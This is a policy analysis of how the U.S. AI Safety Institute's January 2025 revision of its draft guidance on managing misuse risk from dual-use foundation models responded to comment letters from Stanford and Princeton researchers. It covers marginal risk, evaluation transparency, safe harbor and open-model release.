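The researchers also asked that outside evaluations be reproducible where possible. Anthropic, for example, had worked with the biosecurity firm Gryphon to measure whether its models could help with biological weapons. The researchers said such work is more valuable when other scientists can understand it and judge whether it is credible.

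### Monitoring after release

The Stanford researchers wanted developers to publish aggregate information on how people use their models after release, including for malicious purposes. Social media platforms already publish reports on the prevalence of harmful content, and EU law requires them to. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues gave none of the 14 AI developers credit in 2024 for usage reports or for statistics on where people used their models.

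The Stanford letter also asked AISI to endorse adverse event reporting specifically for misuse, in which people report harmful incidents to a central body that can then look for patterns. The federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee had recommended a pilot in November 2023. AISI's first draft already encouraged developers to share verified cases with incident databases, so this was another request to go further.

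Adverse event reporting seems to me the better fit for open models, because a victim or a company that hosts the model can file a report, while the developer may know very little. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives an example from the House investigation. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb told investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. A usage report based on Alibaba's customer records would therefore miss Airbnb's use of Qwen.

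The researchers also recommended that developers periodically repeat their threat assessments, capability tests and decisions about safeguards. After a model's release, new threats can appear, and people can find new ways to get around its safeguards or get more out of it.

### Test scores as a lower bound

The Stanford researchers argued that developers should treat a test score as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better ways to draw out its abilities often appear after release. AISI had told developers to consider what an attacker could achieve with the weights and other tools. The researchers wanted AISI to broaden this to every improvement available when someone runs a model, including better prompts, which require neither weights nor tools. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through a problem in steps, had considerably improved models' reasoning.

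The Stanford researchers' most striking evidence was a study by Sclar and colleagues, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, which found that changing only the format of a prompt could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That was the largest gap found, in models that are now several generations old, so it doesn't show how large the effect is today. The study did show that a developer who tried only one format could badly underestimate a model, and the Stanford researchers suggested that AISI advise developers to try several.

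The lower-bound rule has an exception, which follows from the researchers' point about training data. Overlap between the training data and the test questions makes a model look stronger than it is, while poor prompting has the opposite effect. A developer that hasn't measured the overlap cannot be sure which error is larger, so it cannot safely call its score a lower bound.

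## How did the January 2025 revision answer the two letters?

NIST announced the second draft on January 15, 2025, four months after the letters. It listed the main changes: new appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyberattacks; more emphasis on marginal risk; revisions for developers of open models; and advice for other actors in the supply chain. Excluding endnotes, the draft grew from 19 pages to 58, and the appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks take up nearly half of those 58 pages.

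AISI at least partly met most of the two groups' requests. It did the least on requests for developers to disclose more to the public, and it did not include the sentence on open models that the Stanford researchers wanted.

| Request | First draft | Second draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton: assess marginal risk when deciding on release | Comparison with other tools at the planning stage only | Scope limited to marginal risk; Practice 1.3 and Appendix E explain how to assess it; no mention in the release practices | Mostly adopted |
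| Princeton: test for offensive AI agents | No discussion of agents | Appendix E covers agents in cyberattacks | Adopted for cyberattacks only |
| Princeton: help defend attack surfaces, including through early access | Advice to consider defenses outside the model | Early access for verified defenders; cooperation with DNA suppliers and others | Mostly adopted |
| Stanford: specify what makes an evaluation reproducible | "Enough detail to reproduce it" | Same phrase, plus five elements to describe | Adopted |
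| Stanford: release evaluation code, data and evaluator models | Documentation includes a representative subset of the data | Same | Not adopted |
| Stanford: publicly report overlap between training and test data | Avoid and measure overlap | Same | Not adopted |
| Stanford: account for every way to improve a model's performance | Test reasonably optimized systems | Maximize performance through prompts, software, fine-tuning or other means | Adopted |
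| Stanford: spell out safe harbor terms | Promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts | Same promise | Not adopted |
| Stanford: publish usage data and endorse adverse event reporting | Share verified incidents with databases | Share them with other developers too; members of the public can also report misuse | Partly adopted |
| Stanford: repeat assessments after release | Refine risk thresholds over time | Update risk assessments and safeguards as evidence arrives | Mostly adopted |
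| Stanford: guide other actors in the supply chain | Brief mention | New section with a paragraph on each of eight groups | Mostly adopted |
| Stanford: cover risks other than misuse | Out of scope | Out of scope, apart from a remark on accidents in Appendix D | Not adopted |
| Stanford: affirm that the guidance should not discourage open release without evidence of marginal risk | No such statement | No such statement | Not adopted |

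### Marginal risk, almost everywhere

The U.S. AI Safety Institute states in the second draft's Scope section that the guidance applies to marginal risk, the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Under Practice 1.3, developers assess that risk by comparing the model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models. A company could now cite the Scope section to argue that it has little risk to manage if the model it is releasing is no more capable than several that anyone can download.

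However, the researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had asked AISI to include marginal risk in Objective 5, which covers release, and AISI did not. In the main text, the term appears only in the Scope section and Practice 1.3. Under Practice 5.2, developers estimate the risk of a release partly by comparing their model with "proxy models", which are deployed models with similar capabilities. This comparison has a different purpose and can point to the opposite decision. If criminals already make heavy use of a similar model, the estimated risk is high because they will probably misuse the new one too, but the marginal risk is low because they probably already have what they need. A developer would have to remember the Scope section to know which of the two should decide the release.

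AISI also removed the step in which developers set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each type of threat. Developers now match each dangerous capability to the safeguards it requires, while keeping their overall risk tolerance in mind. The estimate from Practice 1.3 therefore affects release mainly by influencing which safeguards a developer considers necessary.

In the appendices, AISI suggests choosing which chemical and biological weapons scenarios to study by the severity of the harm, the likelihood that a model will help attackers overcome particular barriers, and the "counterfactual effect", its name there for marginal risk. This effect depends on the attacker, since a model may add little for someone who can already synthesize a known pathogen in a professional laboratory but much more for someone who lacks the expertise. A single figure for a model's marginal risk could hide that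 difference.

Appendix E also deals with the Princeton researchers' point that an older model can catch up with more computing power. AISI advises evaluators to consider recording costs and, where appropriate, equalizing them across models.

One of AISI's examples is less convincing. AISI supposes that model A gave "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis" in laboratory tests, and says the developer of model B might conclude that B's risk is manageable because it scores much lower on related questions. But B could be weaker than A and still be dangerous. The argument works better if attackers can already get model A, or if A gave too little help in the tests to matter.

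### More detail for evaluators, less independence for outsiders

The documentation for Practice 4.1 shows the clearest sign of either letter's influence. AISI kept the phrase that the Stanford researchers had called too vague and added a sentence naming five elements, from data collection to evaluator models. Stanford HAI's letter had listed the same five in the same order.

AISI did not ask developers to release the code, and its suggested documentation still included only a representative subset of the test data. In Appendix E, it advised evaluators to consider private data and held-out test sets, so that models cannot learn the answers in training. It also told developers to respect canary strings, distinctive markers that let them find test files and keep those files out of training data. This advice is sensible, but it makes outsiders rely more on the developer's description of a test.

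Outsiders may see even less of the work on biological weapons. Appendix D suggests that developers consider sharing detailed threat scenarios, and risk estimates for specific scenarios, only with a limited group. This is reasonable because a detailed account could help an attacker, but it also means that a company could say its model adds little risk without giving most scientists a way to check.

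The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) did more on elicitation. Its first draft had asked for systems "reasonably optimized" for the test. The second draft tells developers to maximize performance, and Appendix E suggests how. Evaluators can try prompts and agent designs on practice tasks separate from the test, read the records of failed attempts, and supply tools that a human expert would use. They can then estimate how much the model might improve after release. This procedure follows the Stanford researchers' reasoning that a test score is a lower bound, although AISI did not use that term.

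However, AISI weakened some of its recommendations on outside scrutiny. In the first draft, it told developers to rely on external red teams that were "meaningfully independent" of them. In the second, independence is one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. AISI had also recommended that the people receiving information about a company's risk management be independent of development and free to disclose its deficiencies publicly. It deleted that recommendation and described the purpose of sharing such information as advancing the science of AI safety.

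The safe harbor practice barely changed. AISI added the policy to the documentation but did not say what counts as good faith or which terms of service a company should waive. It also included no appeal for researchers whose accounts a company closes. Companies can still write these terms themselves if they want to offer real protection, but the guidance allows them to leave the terms vague.

### Agents, defenders and the wider supply chain

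In Appendix E, AISI asks developers to consider models that work as agents and carry out several steps of a cyberattack or all of it. It recommends testing them in simulated networks and in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a system to find hidden text.

The Princeton researchers also mentioned influence operations and autonomous weapons. AISI has no comparable guidance on either, although in one Appendix C example a model steers a drone around obstacles to a target. AISI also dropped "deception and obfuscation" from the introduction's list of misuses and did not ask developers to release testbeds for agents.

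AISI took up the idea of early access for defenders. It suggests that developers of highly cyber-capable models let verified organizations use them first, to fix flaws before attackers find them. It gives similar advice for biology, where attackers may exploit a company that sells synthetic DNA. Developers could help such companies screen orders, or attach a signed certificate to each AI-generated design, recording where the design came from and what the user intended. AISI did not take up the suggestion to share watermark detectors with social media platforms.

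The Stanford researchers had asked for "similar guidance" for others in the supply chain, and AISI wrote a short section for those groups. It suggests, for example, that sites hosting models adopt terms of service against misuse and monitor for violations. Most of the groups get a paragraph of advice and a pointer to the objectives written for developers, so a hosting company would still have to work out much of the detail.

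The second draft still excludes accidents, bias and other unintended harms. The one exception is a sentence in Appendix D saying that organizations may also consider unintentional harm from researchers who lack safety expertise.

### Open models

AISI softened much of its language about releasing models. In Objective 5 of the first draft, it told developers to widen access "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". It now tells them to base deployment decisions on the available safeguards and how well they work. In Practice 5.3, it replaced "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" with advice to adopt "appropriate deployment strategies". Developers who cannot manage the risk are to consider modifying or delaying the release, and AISI no longer mentions canceling it. AISI also removed from the main text the warning that sharing weights limits a developer's ability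 to monitor and respond to misuse.

Some of the changes are practical. The first draft told open developers to consider other ways of monitoring misuse but named none. Appendix B now suggests that they set up a channel for reports of misuse and work with hosting sites to deal with versions of the model modified for harmful purposes. Appendix E adds that any developer can watch forums, news reports and security advisories. Open developers can take all of these steps, though none would reveal what a careful attacker does on a private computer.

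Appendix D also makes the work more proportionate to the risk. AISI says detailed threat profiles are mainly needed when a model may extend the chemical and biological capabilities available to attackers. Other developers can usually rely on simpler methods, such as comparison with existing models. This would save a small company releasing an unremarkable open model a good deal of work.

The warning that a release is hard to reverse remains in Appendix B. Beside it, AISI now suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API to understand its effects before publishing the weights. The first draft recommended widening access gradually but did not specify that order. AISI also removed the endnote on the benefits of openness and no longer makes that case itself, though it still asks developers to consider the costs and benefits of their safeguards, which could include the downsides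 of withholding weights.

Appendix D is even harder to reconcile with open release. It sorts capabilities by how useful they are for legitimate and harmful purposes and gives examples of suitable access controls. For the mildest category, which includes help with literature reviews and planning experiments, AISI says basic identity verification and monitoring may be appropriate. For laboratory troubleshooting, it suggests also checking that users belong to a suitable institution. A developer that publishes weights cannot do any of this once people have downloaded them. These are only examples, but a cautious company could conclude that almost any capable model is unsuitable for open release.

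The sentence the Stanford researchers proposed would have prevented that reading. AISI did not include it in the second draft or its appendices, and uses the term "open model" only in the titles of works it cites. NIST comes closest in its announcement, where it says that AISI still supports trustworthy open models as well as closed ones. That assurance is welcome, but it has no condition about evidence and does not appear in the guidelines themselves.

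### How much credit the letters deserve

AISI very probably took the five elements in Practice 4.1 from the Stanford researchers, since both list the same items in the same order.

The evidence that the Princeton letter influenced the revision is weaker. Both letters cited "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who signed the Princeton letter. In the second draft, AISI added the essay to an endnote on why dangerous capabilities do not always lead to harm, and gave that passage the new heading "Models are only one element of misuse risk". The letters may have brought the essay to AISI's attention, but its staff could easily have known it already.

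Marginal risk had many supporters. In the endnote to the Scope sentence, AISI cites NTIA's report on open models and the 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Both came out before the letters. AISI had already cited the Kapoor paper in the first draft, and the second draft cites it in five endnotes. The signers therefore probably influenced AISI more through that paper than through their September letters.

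Other commenters also discussed marginal risk. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, objected that AISI treated different kinds of models too uniformly, and suggested using a marginal risk framework to distinguish them. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank, quoted NTIA's finding that the evidence on marginal risk was inconclusive.

The AI Alliance says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the revision. In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed changes in line with its earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines. NIST did not attribute any change to a particular commenter in its announcement, so apart from the five elements, it is impossible to tell whose comments led to most of the changes.

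### What became of the guidance

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 five days after NIST announced the second draft, but the consultation continued. AISI had also based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 national security memorandum. When NIST updated its announcement on February 4, it was still inviting comments until March 15.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, welcomed the clearer scope and the fuller guidance on weighing benefits against risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had also commented on the first draft, submitted its comments, *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on the last day.

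In June 2025 AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took over its unfinished work but had a different emphasis. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called AI 800-1 a draft and described it as an active initiative as of August 14, 2025.

NIST has since taken up some of the same subjects in other work. According to *NIST AI 600-1*, an unofficial web page that tracks the agency's AI publications, NIST released AI 800-4 on March 6, 2026. AI 800-4 maps gaps in monitoring AI systems after deployment, the subject of the Stanford researchers' third recommendation, and identifies human factors as the biggest gap. The same page describes a February 2026 CAISI initiative as the first signal that NIST would write guidance on AI agents. The Princeton researchers had requested such guidance 17 months earlier.
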